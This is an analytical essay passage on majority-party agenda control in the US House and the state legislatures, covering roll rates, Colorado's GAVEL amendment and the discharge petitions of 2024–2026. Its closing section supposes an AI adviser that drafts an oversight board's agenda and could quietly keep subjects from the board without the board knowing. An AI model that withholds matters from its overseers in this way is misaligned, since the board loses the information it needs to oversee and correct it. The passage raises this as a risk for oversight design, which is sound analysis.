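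Majority status may not explain all of that change, because a new majority inherits its predecessor's policies. Suppose every policy stands at 40 when an election moves the floor median to 60. Bills now move policy from 40 to 60, and all members below 50 vote no. The old majority is rolled often and the new one never, although nobody has blocked anything. This effect should fade as the new majority replaces the policies it inherited. This explanation is also less convincing for the years before 1994, when Democrats had controlled the House for decades and Republicans still lost about a third of the time.

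Roll rates within each party give mixed support to the cartel model. Carson and colleagues found that roll rates generally rose with distance from the interval between the floor median and the majority party's median, where the model predicts no rolls. But on final passage before 1994, Democrats to the left of their party's median had lower roll rates than those inside the interval, contrary to the model. Carson and colleagues suggest that after forty years in the majority, the Democrats had already dealt with most of the policies they agreed on, so their leaders turned to bills that pleased the party's left at the expense of its moderates.

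That explanation is plausible, but it changes the theory. Leaders who do this are pursuing a programme for one wing of the party, rather than only blocking what the median member dislikes. The estimates are better evidence that majority status matters than they are for the cartel model's account of how it matters.

Cox and Katz (2003), in *Gerrymandering Roll-Calls*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Election scholars call a system biased if one party wins more seats than the other would with the same share of the vote. Cox and Katz applied this idea to the House from 1879 to 2000, treating legislative decisions like seats, and found a consistent bias towards the majority party. It was strongest in 1889–1910, when Speakers were especially powerful, and after 1961, when the House enlarged the Rules Committee to loosen conservatives' hold on it. The timing again suggests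 that procedure matters, but a bias in decisions can come from promoting bills as well as from blocking them.

### An exact test of blocking

Roll rates also do not show which members vote together. Clinton objects that it is unsurprising that most of the majority party votes together on bills that pass. By a similar standard, the median voter theorem would always be confirmed, because a majority of the House votes yes on every bill that passes by majority vote.

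Clinton's test compares the estimated ideal points of the floor median and the majority party's median, which should coincide if blocking is perfect. The estimates differed in all 17 Congresses from 1967 to 2000, by 0.44 to 0.79 on a scale where the standard deviation of members' ideal points is 1. For the last of these Congresses, with 241 votes, Clinton estimated the gap at 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.40 to 0.55.

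The parallel test of Krehbiel's pivot theory, on the Senates of 1967 to 1989, found gaps of 0.13 to 0.98 between the filibuster and veto-override pivots. The cartel model's failure in the House therefore doesn't favour pivot theory, its main rival. Combining party blocking with the pivots wouldn't help either, because the combined theory would still predict no gap between the floor median and the majority party's median.

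Clinton also estimated where the line between yes and no voters fell on each House bill. It fell between the floor median and the majority party's median on 6 to 26 percent of the bills, depending on the Congress. If the estimates were exact, each of these bills would have rolled the majority party, and that would be far more rolls than researchers find by counting votes. Clinton warns that these estimates are unstable, and the discrepancy is a good reason to trust them less than the gaps between ideal points.

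The gaps are strong evidence against perfect blocking, but much weaker evidence against blocking in general. A party that stopped nine out of ten unwelcome bills would still fail the test if votes on the rest revealed a gap. Clinton accepts that perfection may be an unreasonable standard for such simple models. To judge how much the party blocks, we would need to know how large the gap would have been if it had blocked nothing.

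### Defeats that the roll rate misses

A party can lose control of a bill's content without suffering a roll on final passage. In the nine-member chamber, where the majority party holds the seats from 50 to 90, suppose the status quo is 40 and party leaders bring up a bill at 70. An amendment to move the bill to 50 passes with the votes of the five members from 10 to 50, over the opposition of the majority-party members at 70, 80 and 90. All five majority-party members then vote to replace 40 with 50. The final vote looks like a party success even though three of the party's five members lost the amendment vote that set the policy.

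Counting rolls on amendments would reveal that loss, but it wouldn't test gatekeeping. The cartel model already assumes that the floor will amend a bill to the floor median. An amendment that rolls the party therefore shows that its leaders couldn't protect their proposal, not that they failed to block an unwelcome change to the status quo. In this example, even the member at 90 prefers the amended bill to no bill.

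The roll rate also leaves out bills that fail. Clarke, Monroe and Jenkins (2017), in *From Rolls to Disappointments*, classify recorded votes by whether most of the majority party supported the bill and whether it passed:

| Position of most majority-party members | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| For | Success | Disappointment |
| Against | Roll | Block |

In this table a "block" is a defeat on the floor. A bill that leaders never schedule doesn't appear in the table at all.

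A disappointment is a failure of positive agenda control, because the party got its proposal to a vote but could not pass it. Clarke and colleagues report that disappointments are nearly as common as rolls in the modern House. Both are rare, because leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose. But disappointments often involve important subjects, including spending bills, farm aid, energy policy and increases in the debt limit. A party with a roll rate of zero may still be unable to pass much of what it wants.

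In 2023, the House Republican majority had the lowest success rate of any House majority since 1982 on votes in which most Republicans opposed most Democrats, according to Roll Call's *House GOP had lowest win rate on party unity votes since 1982* (2024). The party had a narrow majority, and its hard-liners had become willing to vote against it on procedure. A low success rate doesn't by itself show that a majority failed to block measures it opposed, because the rate also falls when the party's own measures fail.

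### Does agenda control win elections?

The cartel theory also explains why members let their leaders control the agenda. Cox and McCubbins argue that this control helps the party build a favourable record, which improves its reputation and so helps its candidates win. If that is right, majority-party candidates should do better after a Congress in which their party had more success on the floor.

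Fortunato and Monroe, in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House*, tested this claim on 7,289 House contests and found no direct effect. They estimated many versions of their model, accounting for factors such as campaign spending, incumbency and the district's presidential vote. The theory implies that successes should help candidates most, followed by blocks, disappointments and then rolls. Only about 5 percent of the versions put the first three in that order, and none of those also showed all three to be better than rolls.

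Using the roll rate alone made little difference. Harm from rolls came close to statistical significance in fewer than one version in a thousand. Fortunato and Monroe also found no clear benefit when they looked only at incumbents, gave more weight to votes held close to the election, or predicted victory instead of vote share.

This is a serious problem for the claim that voters reward agenda control, but the 7,289 contests provide less information than their number suggests. They amount to only about 17 elections' worth of House seats, and all of a party's candidates in an election share the same party record. Successes also make up so much of each Congress's record that the remaining variation may be mostly noise, as Fortunato and Monroe acknowledge. The study doesn't show how voters would react to a majority party that lost control of the floor.

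The study also does not measure how much a party benefits from keeping bills from a vote, since those bills are in none of the four categories. A party might gain a great deal by keeping a divisive issue off the floor in every Congress, but if it always succeeded, the study would have no difference between Congresses to detect.

A majority can also lose support by filling the agenda with bills that favour it. Algara and Ryan (2024) used nearly thirty years of surveys in *The Electoral Costs of Legislative Action* and found that approval of Congress fell in the short term when votes on passage became more partisan. Bipartisan votes improved approval only when a substantial part of the minority joined in. A party that blocks everything its opponents like may therefore get policies it prefers but damage its reputation. That would help explain why Fortunato and Monroe found no electoral benefit,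 and would also mean that members support their leaders' control for reasons other than re-election.

### Different amounts of blocking, identical records

Even a complete record of votes can't show how much a majority party blocks. Suppose the nine-member chamber inherits 100 policies that somebody wants to change. Forty lie between 50 and 90, and party leaders keep all of them from a vote. The floor moves the other 60 to its median. Now suppose a second chamber has the same members but inherits only those 60 policies. Its leaders have no reason to block anything, yet its voting record would be the same as the first chamber's.

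Two chambers could have identical roll-call records, with 60 bills and no majority rolls, even if leaders in one had preserved 40 policies that most members wanted to change and leaders in the other had preserved none. An unintended roll would disprove the claim that a party stops every bill it dislikes. Roll calls can also show that the majority party does better than its members' preferences alone would predict, if researchers can estimate those preferences and the policies in dispute well enough.

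Roll-call records don't show how many blocked bills would have passed if they had reached a vote. Counting the bills that died in committee doesn't show this either, because many of them would have failed on the floor or never had a serious sponsor. Researchers can get closer to the number by comparing similar legislatures, some whose leaders have the right to prevent a vote and some whose leaders don't.

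## Comparing legislatures with and without blocking rights

The US states come close to providing this comparison. They have 99 legislative chambers (Nebraska has only one), which the same two parties contest under different rules. In some chambers a committee can block a bill by refusing to hear it or to send it to the floor, while in others it must hear every bill and send it on. Chambers also differ in whether party leaders choose which bills go on the floor calendar or bills go on it automatically.

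### Three places to stop a bill

Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman used these differences to test whether blocking rights protect a majority party from being rolled. Their study is the first part of Jackman's dissertation, *The institutional foundations of majority party power* (2013). They surveyed the chambers' clerks and secretaries about which procedures existed and which ones members used. They then coded whether majority-appointed committees could decline to hear a bill, whether they could decline to report one, and whether majority leaders could keep a bill off the calendar. Finally, they compared majority roll rates. According to Shor and Kistner's *Comparing Leviathans* (2023), the votes came from the 1999–2000 session.

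Roll rates were significantly lower where the majority held these rights, at both the committee stage and the calendar stage. Anzia and Jackman controlled for the size of the majority party, the distance between the parties and the disagreement within each. Size matters because a large majority is hard to roll under any rules. In a chamber of 100, a united minority of 45 needs only 6 members of the majority to pass a bill, while a minority of 20 needs 31. If the states with the most lopsided chambers also had strong committees, a simple comparison would make the effect of large majorities look like an effect of the committees.

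### Colorado removes the pocket veto

Such differences matter less when a single chamber changes its rules, because most of the members stay the same. Colorado changed its rules in 1988. Until then, a committee chair could kill a bill by never scheduling it, a practice known as the pocket veto. Wayne Knox, a Democrat who served 32 years in the state House, recalled in CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* (2019) that a chair could leave a bill in a desk drawer and nobody would hear of it again. The House also had a Rules Committee, which could stop bills that other committees had approved.

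Knox and a coalition of 23 groups proposed the GAVEL amendment, short for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator". They first took it to the legislature, where a committee rejected it on a party-line vote after a hearing. The coalition then collected signatures to put the amendment on the ballot. It passed with 71.96 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Measure Referral, Initiative 8 (1988)*.

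GAVEL requires a committee to consider every bill on its merits and vote on it. Bills go on the chamber's calendar in the order the committee reports them. The amendment also bars party caucuses from binding their members' votes in advance. SNAC's *GAVEL (Amendment)* traces the campaign for the amendment to a binding decision by the Republican caucus in 1987, and notes that the amendment abolished the House Rules Committee.

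The political scientists Mike Binder and Vlad Kogan compared votes in the Colorado House before and after the change. The Speaker, the governor and most of the legislators were the same in both periods. "The majority party lost some votes," Binder told CPR News, as moderate Republicans joined most Democrats to pass bills that the rest of the Republican majority opposed. *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (Kousser 2010) also reports more centre-left coalitions in the session after the change.

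The effect on roll rates was small, however. *Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins 2010) used Colorado as one of two tests of the cartel theory. Student notes on a 2005 version, Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, report that majority rolls were rare both with and without agenda control, and describe the evidence from rolls as very weak. The direction of the bills changed more clearly, as far more leftward bills passed once Republican leaders had lost the power to block them.

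Both results can be true because a bill can move policy away from the majority party's side without rolling the party. In the nine-member chamber, for example, most of the majority party wanted the cut from 95 to 50. Counts of such bills therefore capture changes in the agenda that the roll rate misses, but some are changes that most of the party wanted.

A 120-day limit on regular sessions took effect on January 3, 1989, the same day as the GAVEL amendment, according to King (2026), *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*, a memorandum by the legislature's own staff. Leaders then had less time, as well as less control over how to use it. GAVEL also combined guaranteed hearings, an automatic calendar and a ban on binding caucuses, so we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much each contributed. I would still put more weight on Colorado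 than on most comparisons between states, since voters imposed the change on leaders who didn't want it.

### Kill committees

Colorado's leaders also found a substitute for the right they had lost. They still chose the members of each committee and decided which committee received each bill. CPR News reports that they filled certain committees with members from safe districts who would reliably vote the party line, and sent unwelcome bills there. People in the Capitol call these "kill committees".

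In the nine-member chamber, such a committee could consist of the members at 70, 80 and 90. Suppose the status quo is 65 and the committee receives a bill that the floor would set at 50. All three members prefer 65, so they hold a hearing, vote and reject the bill. The committee would protect any status quo from 50 to 90, the same range that the party's leaders could protect by refusing a hearing.

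The substitute has drawbacks that the pocket veto didn't have. Leaders need enough dependable members, the committee has to spend time on the bill, and its members must vote in public. Leaders may also have needed a few sessions to learn how to use the substitute, in which case a study of the years just after 1988 would overstate GAVEL's lasting effect.

Guaranteed hearings are also practical only if there aren't too many bills. Colorado limits each legislator to five bills a session, with some exceptions, while members of Congress can introduce as many as they like. As of 2019, five other states required committees to hear and vote on every bill, but only Colorado had put the rule in its constitution, where legislators can't repeal it on their own.

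### California's expensive bills

California allows a comparison within a single session. The rules of both chambers guarantee every bill a hearing and a recorded vote in the committee responsible for its subject, and a floor vote if it gets that far. The Appropriations Committee comes between those two stages. Kousser explains that its staff estimate each bill's cost, and any that would cost the state $150,000 or more a year goes on the "Suspense File". Shortly before the deadline for reaching the floor, the committee deals with a hundred or more of these bills at one hearing. Party leaders decide the night before which ones will get a vote, and the rest fail without one. Committee members who defy the leaders can lose their seats, as two senators did in 2005 and two more in 2007.

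Cheaper bills bypass this screening, so Cox and colleagues could compare how the same legislators voted on screened and unscreened bills in the Assembly of 1993–94, when Democrats held the majority. Of the bills that survived the Suspense File, 8 (8 percent) passed with mainly right-of-centre support, compared with 84 (14 percent) of the bills that had never been on it.

Those percentages imply about 100 bills in the first group and 600 in the second. The six-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. If the gap is real, it amounts to about seven bills. The Suspense File would have had to release 15 such bills, rather than 8, to match the rate for cheaper ones.

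Expensive bills may also differ from cheap ones in ways that affect who supports them. Kousser acknowledges this, but points out that the average votes were similar, 60 to 13 for Suspense bills and 61 to 10 for the others. A comparison of bills from the same committees with similar fiscal effects gave similar results.

Cox and colleagues concluded from the two states that majority parties screen out bills that would split their own members and give more floor time to bills that divide the parties. The evidence points in that direction, but the effect is modest. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of student notes on the published article, objects that the majority did far better than the minority even without agenda control, and infers that persuasion by leaders must matter more than formal powers. That inference doesn't follow, because the floor median usually sits closer to the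 majority party's median than to the minority's, so the majority would be rolled less often even if its leaders neither blocked bills nor persuaded anyone.

### The same rules, different roll rates

If blocking rights were the main influence on roll rates, the rates should stay fairly steady when the rules don't change. Shor and Kistner checked this with 687,415 recorded floor votes in all 50 states from 2011 to 2023. The majority party was rolled on an average of 1.2 percent of votes, but the rate was 1.6 percent under Republican majorities and 0.4 percent under Democratic ones.

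The gap in roll rates between Republican and Democratic majorities also appears within chambers where party control changed, so different rules in Republican and Democratic states don't explain it. In Colorado, one of the most extreme cases, GAVEL applies to both parties, yet Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones.

Divisions within the party explain part of the difference. Republican majorities whose members disagreed more were rolled more often, while for Democrats this mattered little. Bills sponsored only by Democrats rolled Republican majorities at a rate of 5.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for Democratic majorities on bills sponsored only by Republicans. Neither pattern explains why Republican leaders let so many of these bills through. Shor and Kistner also found that as the parties in a state moved apart, majorities were rolled more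 often but passed more of their own bills. The theory of conditional party government predicts that majorities will pass more of their own bills as the parties move apart, but that they will be rolled less often.

These findings are consistent with Anzia and Jackman's, because blocking rights may lower a chamber's roll rate even if other influences also make it rise and fall. But the findings count against a strict cartel theory, in which every majority party with the right to block uses it perfectly.

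Congress poses a similar puzzle. Gailmard and Jenkins found in 2007 that majority parties were rolled at similarly low rates in the House and the Senate, as Shor and Kistner recount. Yet the Senate has nothing like the House Rules Committee, and its members can usually offer amendments unrelated to the bill. Senate leaders may protect the majority by other means, such as motions to set a proposal aside. The filibuster, which protects minorities, probably also makes the majority harder to roll. If the majority party has 55 seats, the other 45 senators need 6 of its members to pass a bill by simple majority but 15 to reach the 60 votes that end debate.

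Another approach is to study cases where a party loses control but the rules stay in place. When a chamber splits evenly, neither party controls the speakership or the committee chairs. Kim studied ties in Washington and Virginia and found strong evidence that control of those offices matters, according to Wikisum's *Kim*. Calvo and Sagarzazu (2011) applied the cartel theory to Argentina, where a party had lost its majority in Congress. Such a party may find a blocking right hard to defend. In the nine-member chamber, the majority party needs all five of its members to win a procedural vote on its own. If the member at 50 leaves, the other four can preserve a status quo of 65 only if an outsider helps them or nobody challenges them.

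### Slower change, then larger jumps

Roll rates reveal little about what governments end up doing. Crosson (2019), in *Stalemate in the States*, instead measured policy change between 1995 and 2014 by the number of bills that states passed and by their compliance with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health insurance law. States where majority-party leaders controlled the voting calendar changed policy less than other states, even those whose legislators were similarly divided.

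Crosson treats leaders with blocking rights as additional veto players. Like a second gatekeeper, they slow change only if they would block something that the governor and all other existing veto players would let through.

Both measures of policy change are imperfect. The number of bills depends partly on how legislators package provisions into them. Compliance with the Affordable Care Act moves policy in only one direction, so low compliance could mean either that a state's leaders blocked action or that most of its legislators opposed the law. Finding the same pattern in both measures is more convincing than finding it in only one.

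Blocking doesn't slow every kind of change. Jackman studied state spending from 1982 to 2010 and found that a change of party control led to more volatile spending in states where the majority could block bills in committee or on the calendar. The blocking model can account for both this finding and Crosson's. In the nine-member chamber, a policy that the old majority had protected at 80 dropped to 50 as soon as the member at 50 switched parties. Without blocking rights, the floor would have moved that policy long before the switch, which would then have had no effect.

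### Rules that legislatures choose

Most comparisons between states have a weakness because legislatures usually write their own rules. Suppose that united majority parties would be rolled on 1 percent of bills without blocking rights, and so don't adopt them. Divided parties would be rolled on 6 percent, so they adopt rights that cut this to 2 percent. Chambers with blocking rights will then have twice the roll rate of chambers without them, even though the rights prevented two-thirds of the rolls that would otherwise have occurred there. The bias could also run the other way. If united parties instead give their leaders strong powers, a researcher who measures unity badly will attribute the effects of unity to those powers.

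Howard and Provins (2026) explain in *When Process Becomes Power* that rule changes seldom solve this problem, because chambers rarely change their rules and often change several at once when they do. They therefore compared whole sets of rules across state chambers from 1993 to 2017, sorting 28 rules into those that favour the majority, those that favour the minority and those that treat members equally. The outcome they measured was legislative effectiveness, a score based on how far members' bills get, with the average legislator in each chamber scoring 1.

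The gap between the parties' average scores was about 0.07 wider for each additional rule favouring the majority and about 0.08 narrower for each additional rule favouring the minority, though the second estimate is less certain. The rules favouring the majority had their largest estimated effect in committee, as cartel theory predicts, but the estimate for bills becoming law was almost as large.

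Those same rules were also associated with a wider gap in bill introductions, which happen before leaders can block anything. Minority members may not bother to write bills they expect a committee to block. But the rules may also be a proxy for other differences between states, since the study treats each chamber's rules as constant over the whole period and can't compare a chamber before and after a rule change.

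Howard and Provins found that rules treating members equally, taken as a group, were associated with a larger majority advantage. They included the right to discharge a bill from committee in that group. But Jackman, who looked at such procedures separately, found that they weaken the majority party. Where a chamber's members could discharge bills, vote on committee appointments or change the order of the calendar, the party's blocking rights almost never affected outcomes.

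The two studies measure different things. Most of the 14 rules in the equal-treatment group, such as deadlines and limits on speeches, have little to do with escaping a gatekeeper. Deadlines may even help a majority that already controls what comes first. A discharge rule can also have an effect without causing rolls, because leaders who expect to lose a fight over a bill may release it early, perhaps after negotiating changes that most of their party can accept. Jackman found that members rarely used these procedures, but that their presence alone weakened the party's control.

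## Discharge petitions: when a majority forces a vote

The US House has its own discharge procedure, but for most of its history members rarely managed to use it. Since 2024, at least a dozen petitions have gathered enough signatures to force a vote on measures that party leaders had kept off the floor. These cases show what can happen when a majority overrides a gatekeeper.

### From petition to vote

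The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) describes the steps. A bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee. A legislative day is usually a day on which the House meets, so the count stops during a recess. Any member can then file a petition with the Clerk of the House. Members sign it at the front of the chamber while the House is in session, and the Clerk publishes the names daily. Signers can remove their names until the petition has 218, a majority of all 435 seats. Because vacant seats are included in the 435, a vacancy has the same effect as a member who refuses to sign.

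After another seven legislative days, any signer can announce that they will offer a motion to discharge the bill. The Speaker must then schedule the motion within two legislative days. The House debates it for 20 minutes and votes. If it passes, a signer can immediately move to take up the bill.

A committee can block a petition to discharge a bill by reporting the bill before the motion comes up. There is then nothing to discharge, but leaders can still leave the bill on the calendar. Members now usually avoid this problem by writing a special rule for the bill and petitioning to discharge that rule from the Rules Committee instead. The rule has to spend only seven legislative days there, provided the bill has spent 30 in committee. The petition stays valid even if the committee holding the bill reports it.

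The underlying bill can be little more than a placeholder. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026), which concerned the Epstein files, named a special rule for a bill "to advance responsible policies". A Democrat's 2025 petition named a different special rule for the same bill, according to the Clerk of the House. An old bill with a vague purpose has already spent its 30 days in committee.

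The petition's sponsors also gain some of an agenda setter's power when they write the special rule, because they can decide which amendments to allow. Suppose leaders in the nine-member chamber are protecting a status quo of 65, and the minority member at 40 writes the petition. Under an open rule, the floor would set policy at 50. If the special rule bars amendments, the sponsor can offer 40, and the median member, at 50, will accept it because 40 is closer to 50 than 65 is.

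### A long record of failure

The House created an early version of the discharge petition in 1910, during a revolt against Speaker Joseph Cannon. A 1930s version required signatures from only a third of the House, but members raised the threshold to a majority in 1935. Since then members have filed 676 petitions, of which 44 reached 218 signatures and seven led to laws, according to Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025).

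Those figures probably understate the procedure's influence. Don Wolfensberger, drawing on an earlier Congressional Research Service study, reports that the House adopted only 26 of the 563 discharge petitions filed between 1931 and 2002, but considered the subjects of another 42 by other means. Some of those measures might have reached the floor anyway, but leaders who expect to lose have a reason to schedule the vote themselves. The hearings on the 1964 civil rights bill followed a petition that never reached the required 218 signatures.

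### The petitions of 2024 to 2026

Two petitions reached 218 signatures in 2024. Another eight did so between January 2025 and late May 2026, already a record for one Congress, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker*. At least two more have followed, on veterans' pay and the Epstein files, bringing this Congress's total to at least ten. ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) still put the total at eight in November, which appears to be out of date.

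The table covers nine of the twelve, leaving out three from early 2026:

| Subject | Reached 218 | What the House did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax relief for disaster victims | 2024 | Passed it under suspension | Law, December 2024 |
| Social Security for retirees with certain government pensions | 2024 | Passed it under suspension | Law, January 2025 |
| Proxy voting for new parents in the House | 2025 | Adopted a different arrangement | Petition set aside |
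| Release of the Epstein files | 2025 | Passed it 427–1 under suspension | Law, November 2025 |
| Bargaining rights for federal employees | 2025 | Passed it | Not law by late May 2026 |
| Three more years of health insurance subsidies | 2025 | Passed it | Not law by late May 2026 |
| Faster negotiation of union contracts | May 2026 | Passed it in June | Went to the Senate |
| Retirement and disability pay for combat-injured veterans | September 2026 | Passed it in November | Went to the Senate |
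| Lawsuits to enforce the Epstein law | November 2026 | Passed it 419–4 under suspension | Passed the Senate; awaiting the president's decision on December 4 |

Democrats supplied most of the signatures on the recent petitions. The petition on union contracts had signatures from 211 Democrats and seven Republicans, and the second Epstein petition had signatures from 214 Democrats and four Republicans. Every House Democrat and a few Republicans signed the veterans' petition.

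### The Epstein files

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, opened a petition in September 2025 to make the Justice Department release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Within hours, the House Oversight Committee released 33,000 files of its own. A White House official warned Republicans that helping Massie would be "a very hostile act", according to the Denver Gazette (2025).

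Only four Republicans signed the petition, but once it had 218 signatures, leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, and the House passed it 427 to 1. The Senate approved it unanimously, and President Trump signed it on November 19.

The cartel model doesn't easily explain why leaders would block a bill that nearly all their members went on to support. If those votes reflected what members wanted, the status quo was outside the party's block-out zone. Perhaps leaders were protecting the president rather than their own members. Or perhaps many Republicans preferred the files to stay closed but did not want to vote publicly against releasing them. In that case, by refusing to hold a vote, leaders had kept the files closed and spared members an awkward choice.

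Roll rates would not reflect this fight. Most Republicans voted yes, so the bill counts as a success for the majority party even though its leaders had resisted a vote.

Massie and other lawmakers disputed the Justice Department's claim to have complied with the law, Silverman (2026) reports in *Epstein Files Act Faces New Vote*. The department put its total release at nearly 3.5 million pages but withheld millions of others, citing victims' privacy and legal privilege, among other reasons. Massie responded with a second bill, which would let state attorneys general, survivors and members of Congress sue over withheld records.

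The petition for that bill opened on August 31, 2026, and had 216 signatures by September 16. The House then left for the midterm elections, and nobody else signed for almost eight weeks. The last two signers, on November 10 and 11, were both Democrats. The delay therefore had more to do with the House calendar than with Republican resistance.

By then the leaders had stopped resisting. Speaker Mike Johnson said they were not pressing members to oppose the bill, according to ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026), and the House passed it on December 1. The Senate then passed it unanimously, according to Berger's *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote* (2026). On December 4 the White House would not say whether Trump would sign it. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays.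 Congress could struggle to override a veto because it has so little time left this year, according to Newsroom America's *Second Epstein Files Bill Reaches Trump's Desk* (2026).

### The health insurance subsidies

The dispute over health insurance ended differently. Enhanced tax credits for people who buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act were due to expire at the end of 2025. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, filed a petition for a three-year extension with no other changes. In December, several Republicans unhappy with Johnson's handling of the issue gave the petition the last signatures it needed.

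The House adopted the special rule and passed the extension in January 2026, but the subsidies had already expired. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had been noncommittal about taking up the issue, and the bill had not become law by late May.

The subsidies were going to end on a fixed date unless Congress acted, so delay changed policy instead of preserving it. The required wait of seven legislative days after the 218th signature matters little for a bill that can pass at any time, but it can be decisive for one with a deadline two weeks away. A petition begun months earlier might have avoided the problem, but members often start one only after giving up on their leaders.

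### Few defectors, but a public list

A discharge petition needs 218 signatures, so a united minority party with 200 seats needs 18 members of the majority to sign. In December 2025 the House had 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats, according to the news outlet NOTUS, so united Democrats needed only five Republicans.

The thin majority explains only part of the increase, because Republicans also had one in 2023–24, when members filed 20 petitions and two reached 218 signatures. In the present Congress, members have filed at least 27, and at least ten have reached 218. Massie told NOTUS that Johnson's limits on amendments were partly responsible, because members could previously force votes on amendments to show what the House wanted. This is plausible, and the early successes probably also encouraged more attempts. But neither explanation would matter much if the minority needed 30 members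 of the majority to sign.

Finding even five can be difficult because the names are public. Signing publicly rebukes a member's own leaders and can invite retribution, as ASA (2025), a trade association, points out. Signatures can also understate a bill's support. Seven Republicans signed the petition on union contracts, but 20 voted for the bill in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*. Some of the other 13 may have supported the bill all along but avoided a fight over procedure. Others may not have decided until they had to vote.

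The possibility of punishment changes which policies a gatekeeper can protect. Suppose leaders in the nine-member chamber can impose a penalty on signers equivalent to a loss of 12 units of policy. The four minority members need one more signature, and the member at 50, who belongs to the leaders' party, will sign only if moving policy to 50 gains more than 12 units. Leaders can then still protect status quos between 50 and 62, but not those between 62 and 90. A discharge procedure can therefore shrink the block-out zone without eliminating it.

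The penalty also limits what sponsors can propose. With a status quo of 65, the member at 50 will sign only if the outcome is within 3 units of their ideal. A sponsor who could otherwise have obtained 40 under a closed rule now has to offer at least 47.

Members who are leaving Congress have less to fear from the leadership. In November, ABC News described all four Republicans who signed the second Epstein petition as lame ducks, meaning that they would not return in January. This is suggestive, but all four had signed by mid-September, and a member who signs before losing an election may still have been worried about the leadership.

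### What leaders can do about a petition

Once 218 members have signed, leaders can try to settle with some of them. In 2025 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, won enough signatures to force a vote on letting new parents in the House vote by proxy. Leaders offered a system of paired votes, in which an absent member arranges for someone on the other side not to vote. The House then adopted a resolution that set aside Luna's proposal. The resolution could pass only if some of the 218 signers changed sides or stayed away.

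The Rules Committee can also report its own special rule during the seven-day wait. It did this in 2002 for a campaign finance bill. The House considered the bill under terms much like those in the petition, and it became law. If the sponsors dislike the committee's terms, they can try to defeat its rule and return to their own.

Leaders can also put forward a rival bill. In May 2026, Democrats began a petition for the Major Richard Star Act, which would let more combat-injured veterans collect both full military retirement pay and full disability benefits. The bill had stalled for years over its cost of about $11 billion. Within weeks, Republicans responded by combining the bill with other veterans' measures in a package. The package paid for the increase by cutting disability benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnoea, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge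 petition* (2026).

Some veterans' groups and Republicans opposed those cuts, and the package stalled too. In November the House passed both bills in the same week, as News From The States' *Veterans Day US House vote on contentious bill incenses vets* (2026) reports. The rival package didn't stop the forced vote, but it gave the Senate an alternative that House leaders preferred.

The dispute also illustrates a drawback of bypassing a gatekeeper. A discharged bill may reach the floor before a committee has examined it, found a way to pay for it or corrected its mistakes. The sponsors of the Star Act could reply that committees had already had years to do this work. But the argument for deferring to committees' expertise is stronger when a bill is complicated and few members have studied it.

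Leaders can also give in and schedule the bill under suspension of the rules, which is quicker than the discharge process but needs two thirds of the votes. Of the bills in the table, all four that passed this way also passed the Senate, and three are already law. The two 2025 bills that reached the floor through the discharge procedure itself were still not law in late May. The difference probably comes from the bills' support rather than the route, since a bill that can win two thirds of the House usually has support in both parties, which also helps in the Senate.

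Bills with narrower support can still fail after a petition forces a House vote. Senate leaders can decline to schedule them, and a filibuster or a president's veto can also stop them. Members who risk punishment to force a House vote may therefore change only the public record, although that may be what some of them want.

### Bills that nobody forced

All eight bills in the table that came to a vote passed the House, but that doesn't show that most blocked bills would pass. A petition that reaches 218 signatures already has a majority's public support, so its bill should nearly always pass. Members also have little reason to spend months collecting signatures for a bill they expect to fail.

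Successful petitions thus give only a minimum for the number of blocked bills that a majority would have passed, because a petition can fail even when a majority supports its bill. Thirteen more Republicans supported the union bill than signed its petition. If that gap were typical, a bill whose petition stalled at 205 signatures could still pass with 218 votes. But one case is too little evidence for an estimate, and some of those 13 might have voted no if they could have done so quietly.

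The penalty example suggests that majority-backed bills are most likely to remain blocked when they would change policy only a little, or when the few potential defectors don't care enough about them to fight. Forced votes will overrepresent subjects that members or their constituents care about intensely, such as veterans' benefits. Leaders may keep considerable control over less conspicuous policies even in a Congress with a record number of successful petitions.

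### After the 2026 elections

Republican leaders have considered making discharge petitions harder to use. Axios reported in 2025 that Johnson thought they had become "too common" and would consider changing the rules, while Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted a higher threshold for many such motions. Johnson later said Axios had misquoted him and that he did not expect to raise the number of signatures required, according to The Washington Times (2025).

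If a discharge petition needed more than a majority, a bare majority could no longer force a vote. With a threshold of two thirds of the House, or 290 signatures, any 146 members could defeat a petition by refusing to sign. Leaders with that many loyal members would have something much closer to a true gatekeeping right.

Democrats will decide whether to change the threshold when they take control of the House in January 2027 and write its rules. As of early December, neither party appears to have published a proposal to change it. Democrats relied on discharge petitions in the minority but will soon have their own agenda to protect, though they may not need a new rule to do so. They had won 256 seats by mid-November, with about ten races undecided, according to *Hey, soon-to-be Democratic majority* (Schneider, 2026). Even if Republicans won all the remaining races, they would have 179 seats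 and need at least 39 Democrats to sign for a petition to succeed.

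## AI advisers that prepare the agenda of an oversight board

A board that oversees an AI developer or a public agency might meet once a month and rely on an AI adviser between meetings to read thousands of incident reports, audit findings and complaints, pick the agenda items and draft the resolutions. The adviser has no vote, but it may be the board's only source of proposals and may also be able to keep a subject from coming up. The board may not know that an omitted item exists, whereas a House member who signs a discharge petition knows which bill the leaders are holding back.

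### What boards and public bodies already use

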